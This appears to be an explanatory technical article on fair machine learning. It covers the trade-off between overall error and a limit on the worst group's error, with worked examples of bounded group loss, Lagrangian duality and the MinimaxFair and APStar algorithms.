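# Trading overall error against a limit on the worst group's error in fair machine learning

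## One model, several groups and a limit on the worst error

A machine-learning model is a rule, fitted to past examples, that uses information about a case to make a prediction, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. Its mistakes rarely fall evenly across people, and fair machine learning studies that unevenness, usually between groups defined by race, sex or age. One approach sets a limit on every group's error rate and looks for the model with the fewest errors overall among those that meet the limit. *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) sets out the problem in this form and gives a training procedure for it.

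### Why one model often has to serve everyone

If a developer could fit a separate model to each group, every group would get the model that suits it best, and no group's gain would make another group worse off. But in the US, lawyers commonly read the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as barring different predictive models for different groups, and Title VII of the Civil Rights Act discourages them in hiring (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025, *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* bars lenders from considering race, colour, religion, national origin or sex "in any aspect of a credit transaction". A statistically sound scoring system may, however, use separate scorecards for different age bands, as long as it does not count old age against applicants aged 62 or over.

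According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the bureau removed the "effects test" from these rules in April 2026 and stated that the Act does not provide for disparate impact liability, meaning liability for harm from a practice that is neutral on its face. The rules still ban considering race or sex directly.

Lenders often do not know an applicant's group. The CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* generally forbids them to ask about race or sex, with exceptions such as monitoring data for loans secured on the applicant's home. A lender may therefore have group labels for only some of its records. A limit on group error can still be used, because the developer needs the labels to train and check the model, but the finished model can run without them. Diana and colleagues count that as a main advantage over separate models. It is unclear whether a lender may lawfully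 use the labels even during training, because the regulation is worded so broadly.

Using one model is also more practical because groups overlap. A young Black woman belongs to one group by race, another by sex and a third by age, and it is unclear which of three separate models should score her. A developer could fit a model to every combination, but each would learn from only a small part of the data, and someone would have to maintain them all.

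### How low overall error can hide high group error

A small group has little effect on the overall error rate. If a group makes up a tenth of the population, getting every member wrong adds only 0.10 to that rate.

Face-analysis software can be much less accurate for one group than it is overall. Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026), in *CIFA*, audited models that classify gender from photographs, and formed groups by combining traits such as race and age with conditions such as lighting and image quality. On UTKFace, a public collection of faces, one model was right 92.34% of the time overall but 65.91% in its worst group. The researchers left out groups below a minimum size because error rates estimated from a few photographs are unstable.

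British police run around 25,000 face-recognition searches of custody photographs a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test. That test, the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), included 3,513 searches for people whose picture was in a reference set of about 180,000 images, and the right person came up first in 3,510 of them. Another 3,914 searches were for people who were not in the set, so any match above the chosen similarity threshold was false. At a threshold of 0.8, the false-match rate was 0.04% for White subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. Among Black subjects, it was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women. These rates measure a different kind of error from the first set of searches, at a different setting, so the contrast is less direct than in the gender audit. Raising the threshold to 0.9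 eliminated the false matches but lowered the share of correct identifications to 91.9%. The Home Office has since bought a replacement algorithm.

### Measuring the error

A loss measures how bad one prediction was. Three losses recur in this literature. The 0/1 loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate. The squared loss is (prediction − truth)², and suits predictions of quantities such as income or crime rates. The log loss, used for models that output probabilities, is −log of the probability the model assigned to what actually happened. If a borrower repays, a model that predicted a 0.8 chance of repayment has a 0/1 loss of 0 (with a cut-off at one half), a squared loss of 0.04 and a log loss of 0.22. For a model that predicted a 0.1 chance, the losses are 1, 0.81 and 2.30. The log loss has no upper bound, so a confident mistake can produce a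 very large loss.

The choice of loss affects training because squared loss and log loss change smoothly with the prediction, while 0/1 loss jumps at the cut-off and is much harder to minimise. Developers therefore usually train classifiers on log loss and report 0/1 loss, hoping that reducing the first also reduces the second.

Write L(h(x), y) for the loss of model h on a person with features x and true outcome y. Let the population have n members, of whom |G_k| belong to group k. The *group error* of h on group k is its average loss over that group:

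ε_k(h) = (1/|G_k|) · Σ L(h(x), y), summed over the members of group k.

The *overall error* ε(h) is the same average taken over all n people, and the *worst-group error* is the largest of the ε_k(h).

When every person belongs to exactly one group, these quantities are tied together. The total loss over the population is the sum of the groups' total losses, and group k's total is |G_k| · ε_k(h). Dividing by n gives

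ε(h) = Σ_k p_k ε_k(h), where p_k = |G_k|/n.

Overall error is the average of the group errors, weighted by group size. This formula fails if groups overlap, because it counts some people more than once, but overall and group errors keep their meaning, and it still makes sense to limit each group's error.

In an invented example of this conflict, group A is 90% of the population, group B is 10%, and the developer can choose from three models.

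| Model | Error on A | Error on B | Overall error | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.130 | 0.40 |
| h2 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.9 × 0.12 + 0.1 × 0.24 = 0.132 | 0.24 |
| h3 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.9 × 0.22 + 0.1 × 0.22 = 0.220 | 0.22 |

A developer who minimises overall error picks h1, which gives four in ten members of group B a wrong answer. A developer who minimises the worst-group error picks h3. Neither developer picks h2, although its overall error is within 0.002 of the best and its worst-group error is within 0.02 of the best.

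### The constrained problem

Diana and colleagues' formulation gives the developer a way to ask for a model like h2. Choose a limit γ, the highest group error that is acceptable, and then

minimise ε(h) subject to ε_k(h) ≤ γ for every group k = 1, …, K.

The goal is to find the model with the lowest overall error among those that keep every group's error at or below γ. With γ = 0.24, the limit rules out h1, and h2 has a lower overall error than h3. With γ = 0.22, only h3 remains, and with γ = 0.20, no model meets the limit. The tightest limit that a developer can set is the minimax value, γ_min, which is the smallest worst-group error that any available model can reach. Here it is 0.22. Plotting the lowest achievable overall error as γ rises from γ_min gives a trade-off curve.

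This formulation is useful even to a developer who wants the tightest possible limit. Several models may have the same worst-group error but differ in their errors on the other groups, and solving the constrained problem gives the one with the lowest overall error.

### Randomised models

Three models give only three pairs of group errors. A randomised model, which is a probability distribution over models, can achieve pairs in between. For each prediction, it draws one model from the distribution and uses that model's answer. Its error on each group is its expected loss, which is the average of the component models' errors on that group, weighted by their probabilities. Drawing h1 and h2 half the time each gives errors of 0.11 on A, 0.32 on B and 0.131 overall.

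We can plot each model as a point, with its error on A along one axis and its error on B along the other. Mixing two models in all proportions gives every point on the line segment between them, and mixing h1, h2 and h3 gives every point in the triangle with those models as its corners. A set is convex if the line segment between any two of its points stays inside it. Once the developer allows mixtures, the set of achievable error pairs is convex, because choosing one mixture with probability t and another with probability 1 − t is itself a mixture, and its errors lie on the line segment between theirs.

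Drawing between models at random means that two applicants with identical records can get different answers, and that the limit holds on average over the draws. Some problems don't require random draws. Fallah and colleagues show that for linear models under squared loss, with at least two features and mild conditions on the data, the achievable error pairs already form a convex set. One can also average the predictions of two linear models, which gives another linear model. Because squared loss is convex, no group's error is higher than it would be under the draw.

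### Pareto-optimal choices

A choice is Pareto-optimal if no available alternative is at least as good for every group and better for some group. All three models in the table are Pareto-optimal. An equal mixture of h1 and h3 is not, because its errors are 0.16 on A and 0.31 on B, and h2 has lower error on both groups.

Any solution of the constrained problem is Pareto-optimal when the groups are disjoint and cover the population. An alternative that was at least as good for every group and better for one would also respect the limit and have lower overall error, so the original model would not have been a solution. Fallah and colleagues rule a model out only if the alternative also has no larger a gap between the two groups' errors. Under that definition, a model can stay on the frontier even if another is better for both groups, provided its own errors are more equal.

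Weighting the groups' errors is another way to find Pareto-optimal models. Fallah and colleagues discuss a population in which 90% belong to one group. Weighting the groups by size gives weights of 0.9 and 0.1, but a planner who worries about the smaller group might use 0.5 and 0.5 instead. In the three-model example, equal weights give average errors of 0.25 for h1, 0.18 for h2 and 0.22 for h3, so h2 is the best choice. The right weights can select the same model as a limit on the worst group's error, a connection explained by Lagrangian duality.

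### Lagrangian duality on a small problem

Imagine that someone must pump at least 3 litres of water into a tank, and that pumping x litres costs x² pence. The cheapest lawful choice is x = 3, at 9 pence. Now drop the minimum and charge λ pence for each litre short of 3, with a refund at the same rate for each litre above. The bill becomes

L(x, λ) = x² + λ(3 − x).

This combined expression is the *Lagrangian*, and the price λ, which cannot be negative, is the *multiplier*. For a given λ, the owner of the tank pays least by pumping λ/2 litres, which makes the bill 3λ − λ²/4 pence. At a price of 4, the owner pumps 2 litres and pays 8 pence. At 6, the owner pumps 3 litres and pays 9 pence, and at 8, the owner pumps 4 litres and pays 8 pence.

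None of these bills exceeds 9 pence, the true cost of meeting the minimum. Anyone who pumps at least 3 litres pays no charge or gets a refund, so their bill is at most x². The lowest bill over all x can be no higher. This is *weak duality*, and it holds for every problem of this type. *Convex Optimization*, by Boyd and Vandenberghe, gives a two-line proof. The dual problem is to find the price that makes the lowest bill as high as possible. Here the best price is 6, and its lowest bill equals the true cost exactly, which is called *strong duality*. Strong duality usually holds for convex problems. It is guaranteed for those that meet Slater's condition, which requires some choice that satisfies the constraint with room to spare, such as pumping 4 litres here.

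The best price, or multiplier, also estimates how much the cost changes when the constraint changes slightly. Lowering the minimum from 3 litres to 2.9 reduces the cost from 9 to 8.41 pence. This saving of 0.59 pence is close to the multiplier's estimate of 6 × 0.1 = 0.60. A large multiplier therefore means that tightening the constraint slightly would raise the cost a lot. If a constraint has slack at the solution, its multiplier is zero.

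Strong duality can fail if the pump has only two settings, 0 litres and 4 litres. The cheapest choice that meets the minimum is then 4 litres, which costs 16 pence. At price λ, the bill is 3λ for pumping nothing and 16 − λ for pumping 4 litres. The lower of the two is highest at λ = 4, where both are 12 pence, so every price leaves a gap of at least 4 pence. The gap disappears if the owner can choose a setting at random and only has to meet the minimum on average. Choosing 4 litres with probability 3/4 delivers the required 3 litres on average, at an average cost of 12 pence.

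Randomised models do the same for the constrained problem. The overall error and the group errors of a mixture are linear in its probabilities, and Boyd and Vandenberghe note that strong duality does not require a point that satisfies linear constraints with strict inequality. With a finite list of models, strong duality therefore holds at every limit that some mixture can meet, including γ_min.

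One can also read the Lagrangian as the score in a zero-sum game, where one player chooses x to make the bill low and an opponent chooses λ to make it high. If the player choosing x moves first, they will choose at least 3, because otherwise the opponent can raise the price without limit. This order of play gives the original problem, and the reverse order gives the dual problem. In the pumping example (with a pump that can deliver any amount), both orders end at x = 3 and λ = 6. When λ is 6, the bill is 9 + (x − 3)², so changing x only raises it. When x is 3, the bill is 9 whatever the price. Neither player can gain by changing only their own choice, so this pair is an equilibrium of the game and a *saddle point* of the Lagrangian. By the saddle point theorem, which course notes from the University of Washington use as a basis for duality, the x in a saddle point solves the original problem,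 the λ solves the dual problem, and the two problems have the same optimal value.

Diana and colleagues call the two players the learner, who picks the model, and the regulator, who sets a multiplier λ_k for each group. Their Lagrangian is ε(h) + Σ_k λ_k(ε_k(h) − γ). For disjoint groups, the part that depends on the model is Σ_k (p_k + λ_k) ε_k(h), where p_k is group k's share of the data. The learner's task is therefore ordinary training on weighted data, in which group k has total weight p_k + λ_k.

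## 2018–2019: From equal error rates to a limit on every group's loss

By 2018, researchers were repeatedly training models on reweighted data to equalize error rates across groups. In 2019, a variation of this method limited each group's loss instead.

### Which rates should be equal

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires equal selection rates. A lender, for example, must approve the same share of applicants from each group. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) raised two objections. First, a lender can comply by approving qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from another, as long as it approves the same share of each group. This may happen by accident when the lender has little data on the second group. Second, if the groups repay at different rates, even a model that predicts every repayment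 correctly violates the requirement.

They proposed equalised odds instead, which compares people whose outcomes are the same. Every group must have the same approval rate among applicants who would repay, and also among applicants who would default. Equal opportunity is a weaker version that covers only those who would repay.

Other researchers asked for equal error rates. Equalised odds does not in general imply equal error rates, although del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes (2020), in *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning*, state that it does. Suppose that a model satisfies equalised odds by refusing 30% of repayers and approving 10% of defaulters in both groups. If 80% of one group would repay, its error rate is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.26. If half of the other group would repay, its error rate is 0.20.

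Hardt and colleagues also argued that requiring equal error rates gives decision makers an incentive to improve their models. A lender can no longer benefit from a model that works well only for the majority, so the burden of poor classification shifts from the disadvantaged group to the lender. To equalize error rates, the researchers adjusted a model after training, for instance by giving each group its own cut-off score. That works only if the lender knows each applicant's group when it makes the decision.

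### The 2018 reduction

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, removed that requirement by enforcing equality during training. Their method handles any constraint that is linear in averages over fixed sets of people, such as the approval rate among members of group A who repaid. This includes demographic parity, equalised odds and equal error rates. It excludes predictive parity, which requires approved applicants to repay at the same rate in every group, because the set of approved applicants changes with the model.

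An equality becomes two inequalities. If r_A is the approval rate in group A and r is the overall rate, demographic parity requires r_A − r ≤ 0 and r − r_A ≤ 0. Replacing 0 with a small positive number allows some slack. Let g_j(Q) be the left-hand side of constraint j for a randomised model Q, and let c_j be the highest value allowed. The Lagrangian is

L(Q, λ) = ε(Q) + Σ_j λ_j (g_j(Q) − c_j), with every λ_j ≥ 0 and Σ_j λ_j ≤ B.

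The cap B keeps the multipliers finite. The method then looks for a saddle point by having a learner and a regulator play the game repeatedly. The regulator keeps a running score θ_j for each constraint, starting at zero, and converts the scores into multipliers:

λ_j = B · exp(θ_j) / (1 + Σ_i exp(θ_i)).

The learner trains the model h that minimises L at those multipliers. The regulator then adds η(g_j(h) − c_j) to each score, where η is a small step size, and the next round begins. This update is called exponentiated gradient. If the models keep violating a constraint, its multiplier takes up a growing share of B. With two constraints and B = 10, both multipliers start at 3.33. If the scores reach 2 and −2, the multipliers become 8.67 and 0.16.

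The last round's model may be a poor solution, because successive models can swing from favouring one group to favouring the other. The method therefore outputs a randomised model that picks among the models from all rounds with equal probability. The regulator uses exponentiated gradient, a "no-regret" method, so over many rounds it does almost as well on average as it would have done with the best fixed multipliers chosen in hindsight. The learner gives its best reply in every round. Because of these two properties, the average model Q̂ and the average multipliers λ̂ approach a saddle point, a result Agarwal and colleagues take from Freund and Schapire (1996).

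To decide when to stop, the algorithm computes how much each player could still gain by changing only its own choice. The regulator's possible gain is

max_λ L(Q̂, λ) − L(Q̂, λ̂).

The best multipliers against Q̂ put all of B on the most violated constraint, or are all zero if Q̂ violates none. The learner's possible gain is

L(Q̂, λ̂) − min_h L(h, λ̂),

which takes one more training run to compute. The algorithm stops when neither gain exceeds a tolerance ν.

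If some randomised model meets the constraints on the training data, the output's error on those data is at most 2ν higher than the best such model's, and the output violates each constraint by at most (1 + 2ν)/B. With ν = 0.01 and B = 100, these margins are 0.02 and about 0.01. Raising B enforces the constraints more strictly, but the bound on the number of rounds grows with B².

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on predictions of income, reoffending, bar-exam results and occupational prestige, using logistic regression and boosted decision trees as learners. They varied the slack from 0.001 to 0.1 and plotted test error against the remaining inequality. The method usually reduced inequality substantially with little extra error. The largest relative increase in error was on the Dutch census data, which they used to predict occupational prestige. The method generally matched or beat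 the earlier methods they tried. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, 2026) extends it to tasks with more than two possible answers and to several parity constraints at once.

### How equality leads to negative weights

Suppose that a developer wants groups A and B to have equal error rates. The two inequalities are ε_B − ε_A ≤ 0 and ε_A − ε_B ≤ 0, and each has its own non-negative multiplier. Only the difference between these multipliers affects the Lagrangian. Call it μ, which can be positive or negative. The learner then minimises

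ε(h) + μ(ε_B(h) − ε_A(h)) = (p_A − μ) ε_A(h) + (p_B + μ) ε_B(h).

If μ is larger than p_A, group A has a negative weight, and the learner improves its score by making more mistakes on A.

This can happen at the solution itself. Take the three-model example and replace h3 with a weaker model, h4, which is wrong for 30% of each group. Both h1 and h2 make more errors on B than on A, so h4 is the only choice with equal errors, even if the developer allows mixtures. The learner chooses h1 or h2 over h4 until μ reaches 1.4. At that point, the weights are 0.9 − 1.4 = −0.5 on A and 0.1 + 1.4 = 1.5 on B, and h2 and h4 tie with a score of 0.30. Equal errors therefore require a weight of −0.5 or lower on A. With the original h3, μ = 0.73 is enough and both weights stay positive.

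Yes-or-no classification can avoid negative weights, because rewarding a mistake on someone has the same effect as reversing that person's label and penalising mistakes as usual. Agarwal and colleagues give each of the two possible answers a penalty. The answer with the lower penalty becomes the training label, and the difference between the penalties becomes the weight. For instance, if demographic parity requires more approvals in a group, the multipliers might take 1.3 off the penalty for each approval there. Approving someone who defaulted then has a penalty of 1 − 1.3 = −0.3, while refusing them has a penalty of 0. This person therefore enters the training data as a repayer with weight 0.3.

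With squared loss, a negative weight can't be handled by switching to the opposite label, because there isn't one. One person's contribution is w(y − f)², where y is the true value, f is the prediction and w is the weight. This is a bowl with its lowest point at f = y when w is positive, but a negative w turns the bowl upside down, leaving it with no lowest point. A sum of upright bowls is convex, so a computer can solve weighted linear regression exactly, but adding upside-down bowls can destroy that convexity. If some feature is non-zero only for people with negative weights, the learner can keep lowering the weighted loss by pushing that feature's coefficient towards infinity, which makes those people's predictions worse.

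Diana and colleagues point out that linear regression can therefore enforce equal errors only when the weights happen to stay non-negative. For classification, they used a substitute that fits one linear regression to the penalty for answering 0 and another to the penalty for answering 1, then picks the answer with the lower predicted penalty. Negative weights affect only the values being predicted, so both regressions remain convex.

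### Equality can make a group worse off and help no one

In the example with h4, a limit of 0.24 on each group's error would select h2, which has errors of 0.12 on A and 0.24 on B. Requiring equal errors would select h4 instead, which raises both errors to 0.30.

More generally, moving from a minimax model to one with equal errors cannot lower any group's error. Under a minimax model, no group's error is above γ_min. If every group has the same error rate, that rate is also the worst-group error, so it is at least γ_min. Diana and colleagues note that one way to find the best model with equal errors is to start from a minimax model and deliberately add mistakes for every group below the maximum. This works only if the developer can add mistakes for one group alone, which is difficult when the model has no information about group membership. Otherwise, requiring equal errors may raise error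 for every group, as h4 does. Diana and colleagues later saw both outcomes on real data.

The incentive argument for equal error rates still has some force, since a lender that must give up accuracy on the majority has a strong reason to improve its data on the minority. A limit on each group's error preserves part of that incentive, because as long as the limit affects the choice of model, better predictions for the worst-served group can also lower overall error. Unlike equality, the limit does not require the developer to make predictions worse for other groups in the meantime.

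### Bounded group loss

Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019), in *Fair Regression*, adapted the 2018 method to models that predict a number, such as a student's grades or a borrower's risk of default. They considered two requirements from earlier work. One was statistical parity, and the other was *bounded group loss*. A model f satisfies bounded group loss at level ζ if

E[ℓ(Y, f(X)) | A = a] ≤ ζ for every group a.

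Here X is a person's features, Y the true outcome, A the person's group and ℓ the loss. The left-hand side is the group error ε_a(f), measured over the whole population. Minimising overall loss under this requirement is the constrained problem, with the limit γ written as ζ. The aim would be to serve every group well in speech or face recognition, and to avoid very high error on any group in lending and hiring.

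The theory requires a loss that lies between 0 and 1 and changes by no more than the combined change in the prediction and the outcome. Half the squared loss qualifies if outcomes and predictions both lie between 0 and 1. A rescaled log loss also qualifies if the model cannot output probabilities too close to 0 or 1.

Each group can also have its own limit, ζ_a. With a single limit of 0.22, the only solution in the original three-model example is h3, whose error on A is more than double that of h1. Setting ζ_A = 0.12 and ζ_B = 0.24 gives h2 instead and guarantees that A's error is at most 0.12.

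The Lagrangian is that of the constrained problem, with ζ_a in place of γ. The regulator updates the multipliers by exponentiated gradient, as before. The learner's best response is easier to find than under equality. If the data contain n people, n_a of them in group a, the group's total weight of p_a + λ_a comes to

1/n + λ_a/n_a

for each member, and the best response takes a single call to a weighted learner. No weight is below 1/n, so squared loss stays convex and the labels stay as they are. Suppose that there are 900 people in A and 100 in B, with λ_A = 0 and λ_B = 1. Each member of A has a weight of 0.001, and each member of B has a weight of 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.011. In the three-model example, the weighted totals are 0.530 for h1, 0.372 for h2 and 0.440 for h3, so the learner chooses h2.

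Statistical parity is harder to impose on numerical predictions. It must hold at every possible cut-off, because someone might later use any of them to turn the scores into decisions. *Fair Regression* replaces this infinite set of constraints with a grid of cut-offs and then converts the task into classification. Bounded group loss needs neither step, because the objective and the constraints use the same loss.

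### When no model meets the limit

A model that gives everyone the same prediction satisfies statistical parity, since its predictions do not depend on group membership. It also satisfies equalised odds. Such a model may be useless, but it means the parity problem always has a solution. With bounded group loss, there may be no solution, because there may be no model that predicts every group's outcomes well enough.

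The algorithm can reach a saddle point even when the limit cannot be met, because B caps the multipliers. Without a cap, the regulator could keep raising the penalty for a violation that the learner cannot remove. The algorithm therefore needs a separate check. Once neither player can gain more than ν, it compares each group's loss on the training data with that group's level plus an allowance of (1 + 2ν)/B. It returns the randomised model if every group passes and "null" otherwise.

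With the allowance, an unreachable limit can pass the check. In the three-model example, no mixture brings the worst-group error below 0.22, so a limit of 0.20 is infeasible. With ν = 0.01 and B = 10, the allowance is 0.102, so the algorithm accepts any group error up to 0.302 and returns a model close to h3. With B = 100, the allowance shrinks to about 0.010, and the algorithm returns null because no model has a worst-group error below 0.2102.

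### The guarantee

Theorem 3 of *Fair Regression* covers the algorithm's running time and how well its output performs on new people from the same population. It assumes that the weighted learner finds the exact minimum each time, and that losses measured on a sample approach their true values at a rate of n^(−ω), where ω is at most 1/2 and equals 1/2 for many common types of model. The algorithm also has to use slightly looser limits on the training data than the developer wants, because an unlucky sample could otherwise rule out a model that meets the limit in the full population. When ω = 1/2, the amount of loosening is proportional to 1/√n_a.

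In that common case, and leaving out logarithmic factors in the error margins, the theorem says the following holds with high probability:

- The algorithm stops after a number of rounds that grows at most in proportion to n² times the logarithm of the number of groups.
- If it returns a model, the model's overall loss exceeds that of the best randomised model within the limits by at most an amount proportional to 1/√n.
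- Each group's loss exceeds its level by at most an amount proportional to 1/√n_a.
- If it returns null, no randomised model in the class meets the limits.

If no model can meet the limits but the algorithm still returns a model, the comparison with the best permitted model is meaningless. The bound on how far each group's loss can exceed its limit still applies.

The guarantee is weakest for small groups. With two groups and 95% confidence, the theorem's conditions require a loosening of at least 5.18/√n_a on the training data. That is about 0.05 for a group of 10,000 people and about 0.52 for a group of 100, which is too much to be useful when losses run from 0 to 1. The limit on the number of rounds is also very high, at about 440 million with two groups, ν = 0.01 and B = 100, although the algorithm tests for convergence after every round and can stop much sooner. The theorem shows how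 the errors shrink with more data, but a developer with a small group would need held-out data to check how well a particular model meets the limit on group loss.

All the experiments in *Fair Regression* concern statistical parity, so they do not fill this gap. The researchers predicted income, law students' grades and crime rates in US communities. Their method substantially reduced inequality between groups without much effect on overall loss, except on the crime data, where reducing inequality raised the loss more. They gave a proof for the bounded group loss algorithm but did not run it, so the paper has no measured trade-off curve for it.

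The Python library Fairlearn includes bounded group loss among its constraints. For regression, its *Mitigation* guide describes a grid-search version, which tries a range of fixed multipliers instead of updating them round by round. *Fair and Actionable Causal Prescription Ruleset* (2025), which concerns rules for recommending interventions, extends the idea beyond prediction error by setting a minimum expected benefit for members of a protected group.

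### Using an unreachable level as a diagnosis

Agarwal and colleagues suggest using bounded group loss to look for weaknesses in the data. If no model can bring a group's loss below the chosen level, they recommend collecting more data on that group or finding features more informative about its members. A parity constraint doesn't reveal such weaknesses, because a constant prediction always satisfies it.

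A null result does not identify the cause, however. In the three-model example, the levels ζ_A = 0.12 and ζ_B = 0.22 are infeasible together, although h2 meets A's level and h3 meets B's. The developer can train a model on one group's data alone. If its loss on new members of that group is low enough, the data and features are adequate, and the difficulty is in serving both groups with one model. If the loss is still too high, more data, better features or a more flexible type of model may help. The outcome may also be hard to predict for that group whatever the developer measures.

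Steep trade-offs deserve the same scrutiny, and the researchers saw the steep trade-off in the crime data as a reason to examine data quality for the two racial groups. They added that in some settings it may be best not to use a technological intervention at all.

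## 2020–2021: Making the worst group's error as small as possible

Bounded group loss leaves the developer to guess a level that some model can meet. In 2020, researchers removed the guesswork by asking for the lowest worst-group error that any model can reach. This aim, called *minimax group fairness*, is to

minimise max_k ε_k(h) over all available models h.

The lowest worst-group error is γ_min, which is 0.22 in the three-model example, where h3 reaches it. In *Maximin Relative Improvement*, Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026) treat the groups as players who bargain over a shared model. They call the minimax outcome Rawlsian because it puts the worst-off player first.

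### The 2020 Pareto formulation

Minimising only the largest error leaves the other groups unprotected. Suppose group A is 60% of a population, groups B and C are 20% each, and no model can bring C's error below 0.30. The developer can choose from three models.

| Model | Error on A | Error on B | Error on C | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m1 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.176 |
| m2 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.236 |
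| m3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.300 |

All three are minimax models, but m3 makes more mistakes on A and B than m1 or m2 does, without reducing the error on C. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, call this unnecessary harm. They treat each group's error as a separate objective, discard every model that is not Pareto-optimal, and look for the lowest worst-group error among the rest. This rules out m3 but keeps m1 and m2. They also assume that discrimination has not distorted the outcomes recorded in the training data. If it has, a low error may only mean that the model reproduces the distortion.

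If the loss and the set of models are both convex, every Pareto-optimal model minimises Σ_k μ_k ε_k(h) for some weights μ_k that sum to 1. The task is then to find the right weights. For squared loss and log loss, Martinez and colleagues also worked out what the best model predicts at given weights, assuming unlimited data and a fully flexible model:

h(x) = Σ_k μ_k p(x|k) p(y|x,k) / Σ_k μ_k p(x|k).

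Here p(x|k) measures how common the features x are in group k, and p(y|x,k) is the probability of outcome y for members of that group with those features. The prediction is a weighted average of the groups' own probabilities. Suppose a set of features is equally common in two groups, but people with those features repay 90% of the time in one group and 50% of the time in the other. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give a prediction of 0.86, which is nearly right for the first group and far off for the second. Equal weights give 0.70. There is no trade-off between the groups if people with the same features have the same chance of repaying whatever their group, or if the features reveal group membership so well that the model can make separate predictions for each group.

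The paper's algorithm, APStar, adjusts the weights by trial and error. It trains a model at the current weights and keeps track of the lowest worst-group error so far. It then shifts weight towards every group whose error is at or above that value, and retrains. The shifts get smaller until a new model has a lower worst-group error. In the three-model example, suppose the weights start at 0.9 on A and 0.1 on B, and the first shift goes halfway towards the worst group. The weights become 0.45 on A and 0.55 on B, and the trained model changes from h1 to h2.

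Diana and colleagues objected that APStar had no convergence analysis and gave developers no way to relax the minimax aim in return for lower overall error. Martinez and colleagues had written that it converged in experiments but that a formal proof or a counterexample would be desirable. The missing proof does not seem to have hurt APStar's results. When Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2022) fitted logistic regression to a data set on drug consumption in *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, APStar reached a worst-group log loss of 0.5889, against 0.5894 for Diana and colleagues' algorithm.

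APStar has two versions. One estimates the distributions behind the data and applies the formula above, and the other trains on weighted samples. Diana and colleagues also wrote that APStar relies on knowing those distributions, but this is true only of the first version.

### MinimaxFair step by step

Diana and colleagues' own algorithm, MinimaxFair, is a game between a learner and a regulator. It does not yet enforce a limit on any group's error, so the regulator sets each group's whole training weight, w_k, instead of a multiplier added to it.

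1. Set each weight to the group's share of the data, w_k = p_k.
2. Train the model h_t that minimises Σ_k w_k ε_k(h).
3. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η × ε_k(h_t)), where η is the step size.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are T models.
5. Return the randomised model that draws from h_1, …, h_T with equal probability.

Each group's starting weight is its share of the data, so the first model has the lowest overall error. All the weights grow, but only their proportions affect training, and these shift towards the groups with the highest errors.

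In the three-model example with η = 0.2, the learner starts with h1. After one round, group A's weight is 0.9 × exp(0.02) = 0.918, and group B's is 0.1 × exp(0.08) = 0.108. After two rounds, B has more than a ninth of the total weight, and the learner switches to h2. B's share then rises slowly, because h2's errors on the two groups are only 0.12 apart. After 154 rounds of h2, B has more than five sixths of the weight, and the learner switches to h3.

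### The guarantee

If losses lie between 0 and 1 and the weighted learner finds the exact minimum every time, Diana and colleagues' theorem puts the mixture's worst-group error at no more than γ_min + ε after

T = ln K / (2ε²)

rounds, where K is the number of groups. With two groups and ε = 0.05, this is 0.693/0.005 = 138.6, so the algorithm needs 139 rounds, each with one training run. Ten groups would need 461 rounds. Precision is more expensive, since two groups with ε = 0.01 need 3,466.

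The proof starts by rescaling each round's weights to sum to 1. The learner minimises the weighted error, so its weighted error is no higher than a minimax model's, which is at most γ_min. The regulator uses a no-regret method, so no group's error, averaged over all the rounds, exceeds the average weighted error by more than ε. Each group's average error is therefore at most γ_min + ε. The returned mixture draws each round's model with equal probability, so this average is also the group's error under the mixture.

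The 139 rounds come from a regret bound that assumes equal starting weights, but MinimaxFair starts by weighting each group by its share of the data. For unequal starting weights, the standard bound replaces ln K with ln(1/p), where p is the smallest group's share. If that group is 10% of the data, the guarantee requires 461 rounds instead of 139.

In the three-model example, 139 rounds are enough anyway. The mixture contains h1 twice and h2 137 times, so its errors are 0.120 on A and 0.242 on B. The larger error is well within 0.05 of the minimax value, yet the mixture does not contain h3. A tolerance of 0.05 is too coarse to separate h2 from h3, even though they perform very differently on group A.

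Linear regression meets the theorem's assumption of an exact learner because the weights are never negative. For 0/1 loss, which has no efficient exact learner, Diana and colleagues call their method a "principled heuristic".

Retraining from scratch in every round also takes a lot of computation, so Abernethy and colleagues replace it with a small update. Their algorithm finds the group with the highest loss, draws one example from it and adjusts the model to fit that example slightly better. For convex losses, the excess over γ_min shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of updates. A second version reweights all the data at each update and improves the rate to 1/T. *Parameter-Free Non-Ergodic Extragradient Algorithms for Solving Monotone Variational Inequalities* (2026) continues the work on faster solvers and uses minimax fairness as a test problem, on synthetic groups with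 up to 10% of their labels randomised.

### Minimax compared with equal errors

A model with equal errors across groups cannot have an error rate below γ_min, so a minimax model is at least as good for every group. Martinez and colleagues add that an equal-error model is minimax if it is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other model lowers one group's error without raising another's. If some model had a lower worst-group error, it would have a lower error on every group, so the equal-error model would not be Pareto-optimal.

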